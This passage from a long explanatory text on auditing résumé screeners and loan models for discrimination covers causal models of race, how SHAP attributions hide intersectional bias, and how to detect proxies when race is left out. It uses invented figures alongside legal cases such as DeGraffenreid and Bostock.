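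The same thinking has led to a proposal to replace contrastive explanations with constitutive ones. A contrastive explanation compares a woman who was refused a loan with a similar man who received one, and attributes the refusal to her sex. A constitutive explanation would describe how her sex, income, education and marital status fit together, including any effect of the gender pay gap on her income. It would also describe how she and the man are alike, because those similarities make it unfair to treat them differently. Such an explanation could be much more informative about injustice, but someone would still need a contrast to find out whether the lender treats such men and women differently.

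### The modularity problem

These disputes come together in an argument that Mossé and colleagues call the modularity problem and trace to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. It has three premises:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if she is treated worse than others and her race causes this.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular, which requires that one could change race without thereby changing the model's other variables.
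3. Race is socially constructed partly out of those other variables, such as names and schooling, so one cannot change it separately.

On this view, causal models cannot represent racial discrimination, so matched-pair tests and causal Shapley values do not measure what their users think they measure.

The second premise requires that a change in one variable be conceptually distinct from a change in another. It still allows race to affect other variables. Painting a red ball blue may stop a dog from chasing it, but the painting and the chasing are separate events. Changing the ball from red to blue, however, is not conceptually distinct from changing its shade.

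Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of women. The gap vanished within departments; it arose overall because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A causal analyst would hold department fixed and look for a remaining "direct effect" of sex. This assumes that sex would keep its meaning in a world where men and women applied to mathematics equally often. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so we can learn little about discrimination in our world from the imagined one.

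They accept that an experimenter can vary such features for one person, for example by describing a Catholic who never goes to Mass. But Mass remains a Catholic practice whether or not she attends, so the description does not separate the effect of being Catholic from the effect of Mass. Similarly, if the auditor puts a distinctively white name on the rejected applicant's résumé, her university still has its racial associations. This is a good reason to doubt that changing the name removes race from the résumé, but a weaker reason to doubt that the change reveals anything about race.

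Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) extend the warning to explanation software in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. They compare two explanations that a woman called Nora might receive for a refused loan. One is that she would have got the loan with an income of $60,000 instead of $40,000. The other is that she would have got it if she had not been Latina. Unlike the first, the second requires somebody to decide what a non-Latina Nora would be like. Tools that search for the most similar person with a different outcome rely on a definition of similarity, and the same explanation can be true under one definition and false under another.

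Kasirzadeh and Smart then ask which theory of race could support such a counterfactual. Sceptics deny that races exist, so in their view there is no race to change. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that constructivists cannot treat race as a property that can be changed while the rest of the person stays the same. That leaves the view that race is biological, which Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated. They recommend that developers answer ten sets of questions before using counterfactuals, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

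The questions are useful, but the argument by elimination is too quick, because a constructivist can still test how people respond to signs of race. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. She argues that people defer to the status, not the cape. Weinberger replies that lending somebody a cape and stick is still a good test of whether people treat the two groups differently, even though it does not explain why the groups exist. He adds that the law needs such a test, because an employer may legally reject a person out of simple dislike. Distinguishing that dislike from discrimination requires distinguishing a change in the person's race from a change in everything about them.

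Weinberger avoids the modularity problem by denying that race is made up of its signals. Mossé and colleagues object that he would have to say the same about universities, social class and relations of subordination. He would be left with a thin view of race, and would be rejecting the theory that gave rise to the problem instead of answering the problem.

### Race as a high-level abstraction

Mossé and colleagues' own solution is to avoid putting race and its constituents in the same model. They use structural causal models, in which each variable's value is a function of other variables, perhaps with random noise. Intervening on a variable, written do(V = v), replaces its function with a fixed value, and the effects spread to the variables that depend on it.

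They explain the idea with a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model has one variable for the exact shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) and another for whether the bird pecks. A simpler model replaces the exact shade with a broad colour, red or blue, and keeps the pecking variable. An alignment is a function that maps values in the detailed model to values in the simpler one. Here it maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

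Mathematically, an alignment can connect any two models, so it needs a test. It is causally consistent if two routes always lead to the same result:

- Intervene in the detailed model, then translate the result into the simpler one.
- Translate the intervention into the simpler model, then carry it out there.

Changing crimson to cyan stops the bird pecking, and so does changing red to blue. The same holds for every other pair of shades, so the simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one. If the trainer had taught the bird to peck only at crimson, the alignment would fail because "red" would cover one shade that makes the bird peck and another that does not. The simpler model could not then predict whether the bird would peck at something red.

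This proposal treats race like the color red, and names, schooling, ancestry and appearance like shades of red. A change in race always involves a change in some of these attributes, just as nothing can turn from red to blue without changing shade. The second premise still applies within each model, but no single model now includes both race and names as if they were separate causes. An auditor can therefore accept a thick view of race and still say that race caused a rejection.

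### How the alignment changes the result

Suppose the screener gives the rejected applicant 78 points for her other qualifications, subtracts 5 for a distinctively Black name and 10 for a historically Black university, and shortlists anyone with at least 70.

| Invented figures | Historically Black university | Other university |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctively Black name | 63, rejected | 73, shortlisted |
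| Distinctively white name | 68, rejected | 78, shortlisted |

Suppose two auditors examine the same screener's decision to reject the same applicant, who scored 63. The first aligns race with her name alone, treats university as a separate variable, and finds that race lowers her score by 5 points. Without that penalty she would score 68 and still be rejected, so by this measure her race did not change the decision. The second aligns race with both name and university, and finds that race lowers her score by 15 points. By this measure, she would have scored 78 and made the shortlist if she had been white.

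Both alignments can be causally consistent. The narrower one gives a stable answer because a distinctively Black name lowers the score by 5 points at either kind of university. The broader one also does if it puts the two mixed profiles in their own categories. But if the auditor labels everyone with a distinctively Black name "Black" and ignores universities, that category contains scores of both 73 and 63, and the effect of race could be 5 points or 15. The auditor could take an average instead. If a fifth of Black applicants and no white applicants attended historically Black universities, the average effect would be 5 + (0.2 × 10) = 7 points.

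The right answer among 5, 7 and 15 depends on which differences between applicants an employer may act on, and an auditor cannot calculate that. An auditor who chooses 5 treats the university as a legitimate qualification, or at least as a separate matter. Once this assumption is written down, others can challenge it, for example by replacing the university with one that has similar entry standards and results but no historical connection with Black students. If the 10-point penalty disappears, it is hard to defend as a judgement about quality. If it remains, the employer has a better defence against a claim of direct discrimination, though the criterion could still be indirectly discriminatory.

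An auditor may also think that the university is part of race and still hold it fixed. Mossé and colleagues describe a hiring test in which a man and a woman both wear skirts. This would be a poor way to compare typical candidates, but a good way to find out whether an employer treats gender-nonconforming men worse than gender-conforming women. Similarly, an auditor may believe that Black and white graduates of the same university deserve equal treatment and so compare them even if very few white applicants went there.

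The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice in Bostock v. Clayton County, the case on the but-for test. An employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change the man's sex, but the first keeps the sex of the people he is attracted to the same, while the second keeps his sexual orientation the same.

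### What remains unsettled

Mossé and colleagues do not claim to have found the correct alignment for race, and they treat whether one alignment could work across many settings as an open and largely empirical question. A screener for nursing jobs and one for law firms might respond to names, universities and neighbourhoods so differently that no single "race" variable summarises the effects, even approximately. How much inconsistency to tolerate is partly a moral question, since averaging can hide severe treatment of a small group. In *Causal agnosticism about race*, Tolbert argues that race often violates the conditions for inferring that something is a cause, so it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race is one.

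The framework gives another reason why it is hard to show that a system does not discriminate. To conclude that race had no effect, an auditor would have to examine every morally relevant comparison, and a test that changed only names would not cover them all.

Auditors can also choose between two meanings of "because of race". Mossé and colleagues illustrate them with a child, Oona, who may not watch *Game of Thrones*. One can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or whether she could if society had different norms about childhood. Applied to race, the first question concerns what they call attribute discrimination, where a person would have fared better as a member of another race. The second concerns norm discrimination, where she would have fared better if race itself had been constituted differently. An auditor can approach the first question by editing a résumé. The second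 would require a model of a society with different schools, careers and hiring records, and probably a screener trained on that society's data.

Finally, the framework assumes that race can be built from more basic attributes. Some theorists hold that race, class and gender constitute one another, so that none can be described fully without the others. Mossé and colleagues set this possibility aside, but suggest that a modeller could treat race as an abstraction from class and gender in one context, and gender as an abstraction from class and race in another. An auditor examining why a screener rejected a Black woman would then have two models of the same decision and need a way to choose between them or combine them.

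## Feature attribution when the bias falls on a combination of identities

When a résumé screener rejects a Black woman, a SHAP explanation gives one number for her race and another for her gender. If the screener marks down Black women but not Black men or white women, neither number shows that the penalty depends on the combination. The numbers still add up correctly, and auditors can sometimes recover the bias if they know how the software calculates them, but they may miss it if they look only at the usual summary chart.

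### Calculating a Shapley value

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the players are the model's input features and the payoff is the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. The share of feature i, as Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, define it, is

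φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. M is the number of features, and f(S) is the score to expect for an applicant when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected score when feature i becomes known too. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

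A hypothetical screener gives 80 points to every applicant except Black women, who get 0. A quarter of the applicants are Black, 40% are women, and race and gender are independent, so Black women make up a tenth of the applicants. The average score is 0.9 × 80 = 72.

Someone who knew only that an applicant was Black would expect 48 points, because 60% of Black applicants are men with 80 points each. Someone who knew only that she was a woman would expect 60, because three quarters of the women are white. Two features can come in two orders:

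- If race comes first, her expected score falls from 72 to 48 and then to 0, so race accounts for −24 and gender for −48.
- If gender comes first, it falls from 72 to 60 and then to 0, so gender accounts for −12 and race for −60.

Averaging over the two orders gives −42 for race and −30 for gender. These sum to −72, the difference between her score and the average. The same steps give the values for everyone else.

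| Invented figures | Share of applicants | Score | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10% | 0 | −42 | −30 |
| Black men | 15% | 80 | −12 | +20 |
| White women | 30% | 80 | +14 | −6 |
| White men | 45% | 80 | +4 | +4 |

A Black man gets −12 for race, although he would have had the same score if he were white. The −12 comes from the order in which race is revealed before gender, when he could still be a woman. If he saw only his own explanation, he might reasonably conclude that the screener had lowered his score for being Black.

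With thousands of applicants, analysts usually rank features by the average size of their values, ignoring signs. Race then scores (0.1 × 42) + (0.15 × 12) + (0.3 × 14) + (0.45 × 4) = 12, and gender scores 9.6. If the screener also adds 30 points for a relevant certificate, which half of each group holds, the certificate contributes +15 for those who have it and −15 for those who don't, so it scores 15 and ranks first. Race and gender both rank below the certificate, even though being a Black woman lowers an applicant's score by 80 points and lacking the certificate lowers it by 30.

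### The 120-applicant experiment

Huang and colleagues' hiring model, which rejected all ten Black women among its 120 applicants, produced a chart of this kind. The researchers had planted a known bias in the model so that they could check explanations against it. The neural network received five facts about each applicant: teamwork skills, relevant experience, willingness to work night shifts, gender and race. It was neutral towards Black men, white men and white women, and it rejected 72% of applicants on average.

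Huang and colleagues then ran Kernel SHAP, a version of the software that works with any model. It varies an applicant's features, records how the score changes and fits a linear regression to the results. On average, night shifts and experience had the most influence, while race and gender looked negligible. The two individual explanations they examined gave no more cause for concern. One attributed a man's success mostly to his willingness to work nights. The other attributed a woman's rejection to her inability to work nights and her lack of experience, with race and gender counting slightly in her favour.

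The planted bias probably changed few decisions, perhaps only three out of 120. If the 72% rejection rate covers all applicants, the model rejected about 86 people, including 76 (69%) of the 110 who were not Black women. Since the ten Black women were equally qualified on average, an unbiased model would probably have rejected about seven of them anyway. The bias cut their chances of acceptance from about three in ten to zero.

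### Why the chart was misleading

Huang and colleagues blame the additive form of the explanation, the comparisons behind it and the averaging across applicants. The first two are part of SHAP, so they affect even a single applicant's explanation. Analysts choose to average afterwards, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, although analysts often have little alternative because there are so many applicants.

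The additive form is a problem because the explanation has one term for each feature and none for a pair. When the effect of one feature depends on another (an interaction), the software has to divide that effect between the two, and the result doesn't show that it has done so. A second screener might start everyone at 106 points, then subtract 56 from every Black applicant and 50 from every woman. A Black woman again scores 0, the average is again 72, and her attributions are again −42 for race and −30 for gender. Her explanation is therefore the same whether the screener penalises Black people and women in general or only Black women.

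Comparing her explanation with a Black man's would reveal the difference between the two screeners. The screener with separate penalties also gives him −42 for race, whereas the original gives him −12. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) points out that a single explanation merges interactions with separate effects, but patterns across many explanations can still reflect the interactions.

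Dividing the effect of an interaction between features can be reasonable when the features are two symptoms, but it is much less useful to someone who needs to know whether an employer has, in effect, a rule against Black women. Lundberg and colleagues told 34 people that a patient's risk of a disease rose from 20 to 80 when the patient had both a fever and a cough, and asked them to share out the 60 points. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP produces.

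Huang and colleagues object to SHAP's comparisons because it changes race and gender separately. They would prefer to switch each applicant between "Black woman" and "not a Black woman" and see how the decision changes. SHAP also includes the effect of changing a white man into a white woman or a Black man. These changes make no difference to the score, so including them dilutes the result.

In the invented example, this matters less for Black women than for everyone else. The preferred switch would change anyone's score by 80 points. A Black woman's race and gender values total −72, which is 8 points short because SHAP compares her with an average that includes other Black women. A white man's values total only +8, because SHAP measures how far his identity moved his score from the average. The switch measures how many points he would lose as a Black woman, which is often the figure an auditor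 looking for discrimination will want.

Huang and colleagues also argue that SHAP gives small changes to an applicant more weight than large ones. The formula does not support this in general, because it gives every position in the order the same total weight. The effect of adding race first, when nothing else is known, counts as much as the effect of adding it last, when everything else is fixed.

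Averaging hides the bias because few applicants are Black women, so their value of 42 for race contributes only 4.2 points to the average of 12. An auditor can avoid this problem without new software.

### Three remedies

Lundberg and colleagues extended Shapley values to pairs of features. For two features, the interaction value is the expected score when both are known, minus the expected scores when only one is known, plus the average score. For a Black woman applying through the first screener, this is

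0 − 48 − 60 + 72 = −36.

With more features, the calculation averages this quantity over the sets of other features that might already be known. The certificate doesn't change the answer because its 30 points are the same for every group. Removing the interaction leaves −24 for race and −12 for gender, so her explanation now has three parts that still add up to −72. The software splits the interaction into two equal entries of −18, one for race with gender and one for gender with race, so anyone who looks at only one will report half the effect.

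A white man gets +8 for race, +8 for gender and −8 for the interaction. Knowing either that he is white or that he is a man is enough to rule out the penalty, so the −8 corrects for counting that advantage twice. It doesn't indicate a bias against white men. The figures would be simpler if the auditor compared everyone with a white man instead of with the average applicant. A Black woman would then get 0 for race, 0 for gender and −80 for the interaction, which is exactly the screener's rule. However, this would make white men the standard for comparison, and the auditor should say so.

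Another remedy is to treat race and gender as one feature with four values. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) automates this by searching for features that interact and giving each set of them a joint attribution. On the first screener, the joint value is −72 for a Black woman and +8 for anyone else, so no Black man receives a misleading penalty for his race. Huang and colleagues had written that confirming their finding conclusively would require a new method that could change two features as a unit. Sivill and Flach's method comes close to that.

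The third remedy, which Huang and colleagues tried, is to average the ordinary SHAP values within each subgroup. In the invented example, the chart for Black women then shows race at 42, gender at 30 and the certificate at 15, which makes the bias obvious. The other two remedies do not make it obvious if the auditor still averages over everybody.

| Invented figures | Value for a Black woman | Average size over all applicants |
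|---|---|---|
| Race and gender separately | −42 and −30 | 12 and 9.6 |
| Race, gender and their interaction | −24, −12 and −36 | 12, 9.6 and 14.4 |
| Race and gender as one feature | −72 | 14.4 |
| Certificate | +15 or −15 | 15 |

Even the best-suited representation of identity ranks below the certificate in the right-hand column. A single subgroup chart can also suggest the wrong bias. For Black men, gender scores 20, the certificate 15 and race 12, which could look like a general preference for men. The auditor needs all four charts to see that only Black women lose points.

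### What the remedies cost

Interaction values take much longer to compute as the number of features grows. A screener with 100 features has 4,950 pairs of features and 161,700 triples, and detecting a bias against older Black women might require some of the triples. For a medical dataset with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that methods that work with any model would take almost two days on a single processor to compute ordinary Shapley values, and more than three years to compute interaction values. Their own algorithm makes exact calculation practical, but only for models built from decision trees. For other models, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, a 2026 paper, describes existing estimators of higher-order interactions as either slow or inaccurate. An auditor who already suspects a bias involving race and gender can avoid most of this computation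 by calculating the interaction value for that pair alone.

Grouping features that interact can produce groups too large to explain a decision. If race interacts with gender, and gender interacts with career breaks, Sivill and Flach's method puts all three in one group. If all of a screener's features interacted, the method would put every feature in one group, and that group's attribution would just be the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline.

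Reporting by subgroup takes little computation, but the groups soon become tiny as attributes are combined. Suppose 1,000 people apply through the invented screener, 40% of them are over 40, 10% are disabled, and the attributes are independent. There would be 100 Black women but only four disabled Black women over 40, and an average over four people is a poor guide to the next one. *MESD* (2026) proposes a measure of how stable explanations are across such groups. It handles noisy estimates by shrinkage, which pulls the figures for small groups towards a common value. This reduces false alarms, but it can also understate a real bias against a small group.

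Checking only larger groups can also miss bias. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026) describes a model that treated people in its "Africa" category fairly overall but was significantly unfair to the Muslims among them.

The more groups an auditor examines, the more often chance will produce something that looks like discrimination. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a model that rejected each Black woman with a probability of 69% would reject all ten about one time in 40. Ten rejections are therefore fairly strong evidence of bias if the auditor suspected it from the start, but weak evidence if she found the pattern by looking through 100 groups. Software such as *humancompatible.detect* (2025) searches for a group that suffers a bias, so the auditor doesn't have to measure every group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends adding a separate bias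 term for an intersecting group when experts have reason to expect discrimination against it. This keeps the number of tests small, but only protects groups whose treatment the experts know about.

A search also needs the right standard of comparison. Many audits of language models report an intersectional bias when a combination of identities differs from a reference group by more than either identity does alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal et al., 2026) shows that this test can report a bias even when the identities do not interact. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher for anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher for depression. A Muslim woman who gets only these two increases lies √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference group, which is farther than either identity alone, so the test flags her.

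They tried this test on 150 artificial datasets without interactions, and it wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 subgroups in each. Their own test predicts each subgroup's ratings by adding up the separate effects of its attributes, then looks for departures from that prediction. It wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 subgroups per dataset and found 84% of the interactions they later planted. It did less well when they rounded the ratings to whole numbers, as on a questionnaire. It then flagged at least one subgroup in 20% of the datasets without planted interactions.

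Rahul and colleagues then had 13 open language models rate 10,000 fictional Indian people on 82 questionnaire items. On average, their test flagged 3.0% of subgroups and the usual test flagged 7.1%, with few subgroups flagged by both. Even with 10,000 people, 47 combinations of caste and class were too rare to test. When the researchers changed only caste and class in the descriptions, they found an interaction between the two in 12 of the 13 models. These results suggest that interactions in real models can be uncommon and easy to miss, but the ratings concern personality and mood, so they do not show that anyone would lose a job.

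### Intersectionality and interaction terms

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989, partly in response to a case about layoffs at a General Motors plant in St Louis. According to the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed only one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. By late 1973, 155 of its about 8,500 employees were Black women. In January 1974 the company laid off more than 2,000 workers, starting with the most recently hired, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

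Five of them sued. In 1976 the trial court ruled that they could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination, partly because the company had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act. It told the plaintiffs to pursue race discrimination through another case against the company. The appeals court did not fully accept this reasoning, but it upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent the rest back to the trial court.

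Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, observed that the women hired in those earlier years were white. The trial court had therefore let white women's experience define sex discrimination and Black men's experience define race discrimination. White men's claims of reverse discrimination usually combine race and sex too, but Crenshaw knew of no court that had rejected one for that reason. In her view, courts regard Black women as a special combination because they differ from a white male norm in both race and sex. Her argument is a reason to be cautious about explanations that use a white man as the reference applicant.

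Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and researchers often represent this as a statistical interaction. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (2025), Kanubala and Valera tested whether common fairness metrics detect such an interaction. They simulated loan decisions in five scenarios: no bias, a bias on one attribute, separate biases on race and gender, a bias on the combination alone, and all of these biases together. The metrics were higher for the separate biases than for the bias on the combination alone, and they rose when either kind of bias became stronger.

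How the two kinds of bias compare depends on how strong Kanubala and Valera made each one. Their finding that the same metric value can have different causes is more secure. One of the metrics is 1 minus the ratio of the worst-treated subgroup's result to the best-treated subgroup's. Applied to average scores, it gives 1 − 0/80 = 1 for the invented screener that penalises only Black women and 1 − 0/106 = 1 for the screener with separate penalties.

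They also define discrimination as intersectional only if neither race nor gender has an average effect of its own. Under the first invented screener, women average 60 points and men 80, while Black applicants average 48 and white applicants 80. Its discrimination would therefore count as "compounded", even though it has no general penalty for race or gender. The same is true of the simulated data that Kanubala and Valera label intersectional, because a penalty on Black women alone also lowers the averages for women and for Black people.

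Whether an interaction exists can even depend on which output the auditor examines. The screener with separate penalties gives white men 106 points, white women 56, Black men 50 and Black women 0. If the employer shortlists everyone with at least 50 points, it rejects only the Black women. Their grievance is the same whichever output is examined, but an interaction would appear in an explanation of the shortlist and not in an explanation of the scores.

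Crenshaw's criticism also applies to policies that harm all women but harm Black women most. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. The court refused to let her represent all female employees because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She had to rely on statistics about Black women alone, and the court found no disparate impact. The company employed so few Black women that promoting two of them to supervisor would have matched their share of the workforce. An auditor who reports results only for the smallest subgroup can weaken a claim in the same way, so the figures for all women and all Black applicants belong beside those for Black women.

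An interaction term would not have detected the bias in the General Motors layoffs. Huang and colleagues cite the case as a real intersectional bias and write that the company fired every Black woman at the plant, but the company used a seniority rule that treated everyone with the same hiring date alike. A SHAP explanation that treated the inputs as independent would attribute the layoffs entirely to the hiring date and nothing to race, gender or their interaction. The company had kept women off most assembly-line work until 1970, and none of the women it employed to make seats and upholstery was Black. An auditor would have to examine that hiring history to find out why the Black women had so little seniority.

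## Feature attribution when the model never sees the protected attribute

Organisations usually try to avoid direct discrimination by training their models without race or sex. A SHAP chart for a résumé screener trained this way has no bar for race. An auditor can add race as an extra column, but the usual software will give that column a value of zero because the screener ignores it.

An attribution score of zero for race is correct when the screening software never receives race as an input, but the software may still sort applicants by race through proxies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a proxy can also be a combination of inputs, such as the sites in a browsing history.

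### Three answers about an unused attribute

Suppose half of the applicants are Black, half are white, and all live in one of two postcodes, North and South. 80% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white applicants live in South. The screener gives 70 points to anyone from North and 50 to anyone from South, so the average is 60. A Black applicant from South scores 50, which is 10 points below average, and the explanation must divide that difference between her race and her postcode.

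Her Shapley values average over the two orders in which race and postcode can be revealed. Revealing race second never changes her expected score, because the postcode already determines it. The methods differ in the expected score they assign when only her race is known.

Marginal Shapley values treat the features as independent, so the software fills in the missing postcode by drawing from all applicants. The expected score stays at 60, so race gets an attribution of 0 and the postcode gets −10.

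To calculate conditional values, which respect the correlation between race and postcode, the method draws the postcode from Black applicants only, so the expected score is (0.8 × 50) + (0.2 × 70) = 54. If race comes first, it accounts for −6 and the postcode for −4. If the postcode comes first, it accounts for the full −10. Averaging over the two orders gives −3 for race and −7 for the postcode.

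For causal values, the software uses the auditor's causal diagram to work out how the postcode would change if somebody set the applicant's race. If landlords and lenders steered Black families to South, the diagram has an arrow from race to postcode and the values are again −3 and −7. If some third factor produced the correlation, setting her race would not move her, and race gets 0. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, derived these patterns for a linear model that ignores one of its two inputs. (An auditor who regards neighbourhood as part of race could not draw either diagram.)

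In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) proposed a variant that uses only the feature orders in which causes precede their effects. When race comes first, its attribution is −6.

| Invented figures, Black applicant from South | Race | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −10 |
| Conditional | −3 | −7 |
| Causal, race influences postcode | −3 | −7 |
| Causal, a third factor influences both | 0 | −10 |
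| Asymmetric, race first | −6 | −4 |

Researchers disagree about which of these to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal values, and Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional approach causally unsound. In the example, a white applicant from South also scores 50, but her conditional values are +3 for race and −13 for the postcode. The screener treated these two neighbours identically, but their conditional values make it appear to have favoured one of them for being white.

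Heskes and colleagues object to marginal values because they leave out causes that work through other features. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the choice depends on the application. That seems right for an audit, since a marginal value shows whether the software uses race as an input, while a conditional value can show that the software's scores carry information about race, though not why.

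Most SHAP charts show marginal values, which are much easier to estimate. The software's name for them, "interventional", is misleading here because the intervention changes a number entered into the model, not anything in an applicant's life.

Asymmetric and ordinary Shapley values can differ greatly on real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The ordinary Shapley value for sex was fairly small, but when they placed age, sex, race and native country before the other features, sex had the largest value of any feature. Sex predicted marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network used. This result depends on the assumed order, and asymmetric values can be fragile. Heskes and colleagues give an example in which two features share the credit equally until the analyst adds a causal arrow of zero strength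 between them, and then one feature gets all of it. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, found other cases where the attributions were arguably wrong.

### A counterexample

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) show in *Beyond Demographic Parity* that a conditional value of zero does not rule out a link between the scores and the protected attribute.

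In their counterexample, an input x is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected attribute is x². People with x = 1 or −1 form one group, and people with x = 2 or −2 form the other. If the model's score is 60 + 10x, the first group scores 50 or 70 and the second scores 40 or 80. Both groups average 60, so knowing someone's group does not change their expected score, and the conditional value of the group is zero for everybody. The marginal value is also zero, because the model uses only x. But an employer who shortlists people with at least 75 points will take half of the second group and nobody from the first.

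### Guessing the group from the explanations

Mougan and colleagues therefore ignore the protected attribute's own value and look for traces of the attribute in all the others. Their test has four steps:

1. Compute Shapley values for a large set of applicants whose group is known, leaving out any value for the protected attribute itself.
2. Train a second model, the "inspector", to guess each applicant's group from those values.
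3. Try the inspector on applicants it has not seen.
4. If it beats chance, examine which attributions it relied on.

They measure the inspector's success by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. Plain accuracy would be a worse measure when groups differ in size, since an inspector that always guessed "white" would be right 90% of the time if 90% of applicants were white.

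In the postcode example, each applicant's postcode value is either −10 or +10, and the inspector would predict "Black" for −10. Its AUC would be (0.8 × 0.8) + ½(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8, even though the marginal value of race is zero for every applicant.

The test detects whether the model uses inputs related to the protected attribute, not merely whether the data contain them. Mougan and colleagues created artificial data in which one input was correlated with the protected attribute but irrelevant to the outcome. An inspector trained on the raw inputs raised a false alarm, while one trained on attributions had an AUC near 0.5. On US census data, inspectors that compared white people with those recorded as "Other" had AUCs between 0.69 and 0.79 on four prediction tasks. Switching from marginal to conditional values made almost no difference, at least with the linear models they used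 for this comparison.

A result reliably above 0.5 shows that the model's attributions differ between the groups. Mougan and colleagues call this unequal treatment, but it need not be unequal treatment in the legal sense. In one of their examples, a model adds two inputs together. One group tends to be high on the first input and low on the second, and the other group tends to be the reverse. The model applies the same rule to everybody and the two groups have the same distribution of scores, yet it fails the test. A screener that counted experience and certificates equally would also fail if women tended to have more of one and men more of the other.

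The implication does hold in the opposite direction, because the attributions add up to the score. If the attributions are independent of group, the groups must have the same distribution of scores. But an AUC of 0.5 doesn't prove that the attributions are independent of group, because the inspector may be too simple to detect a difference. Mougan and colleagues mostly used logistic regression, which would score exactly 0.5 on their own counterexample because it can only rank people from low x to high x, and the second group is at both ends. A decision tree would identify the groups perfectly.

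The test also requires the applicants' group membership, but not a record of who turned out to be good at the job. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) therefore proposes using the test to check a deployed model before its predictions affect anyone.

### Searching the inputs for proxies

An auditor can also look for proxies without explaining the model. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the lending company Upstart, divides each input into regions and estimates what proportion of the people in each region belong to a given group. The input counts as a proxy if any region reveals enough about group membership.

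Looking at regions matters because a feature can have a weak overall correlation with the protected attribute even when a few of its values reveal that attribute. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and 20 of the women list a women's college. The correlation between listing one and being a woman is only about 0.1, even though everyone who lists one is a woman.

Sharma also adjusts the threshold to the size of the group. If π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the required strength of evidence, a region is flagged when the group's share there reaches

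T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

In the postcode example, π is 0.5 and Black applicants make up 80% of South, so B = 4. For a group that makes up 3% of all applicants, a postcode where it makes up 11% would be equally strong evidence. A fixed threshold of 95% would require B = 19 for the larger group and about 614 for the smaller one, so proxies for small minorities would almost never be flagged.

This test examines one input at a time, so it misses proxies that work only in combination. It will also flag an input that the model barely uses. Lenders often have to infer race from surnames and addresses, which makes the estimates less accurate. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to compensate.

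### What happens when race is dropped

Removing race from the training data can turn a harmless input into a proxy for race. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this induced discrimination. They detect it by measuring how much the influence of the other features differs between a model trained with the protected attribute and one trained without it.

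The invented screener could have arisen this way. Suppose it learned from recruiters who started everyone at 75 points, took off 25 for being Black and took off 5 for living in South, which meant a long commute. A model trained with race would learn those two penalties. A model trained without race can only learn the average score for each postcode:

- North: (0.8 × 75) + (0.2 × 50) = 70
- South: (0.2 × 70) + (0.8 × 45) = 50

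The penalty for living in South has grown from 5 points to 20. The extra 15 points are the recruiters' racial penalty, now applied through address, so white applicants from South lose them too.

To remedy this, Grabowicz and colleagues train the model with race and then average its predictions for each applicant over the population's racial mix. In this example, every applicant would lose 12.5 points, half of the racial penalty, and the postcode penalty would return to 5 points. The gap between the average white and Black scores would be 3 points, compared with 12 under the model trained without race.

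In their simulations, when they dropped the protected attribute, a feature correlated with it gained influence as the correlation grew. Their remedy prevented this. Some established methods that enforced a fairness constraint did worse than expected, giving more influence to a feature as its correlation with the protected attribute grew, even though the feature had no bearing on the outcome. On three real datasets, covering reoffending, credit and income, most of the established methods produced smaller gaps in outcomes than the remedy, but they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of features correlated with it.

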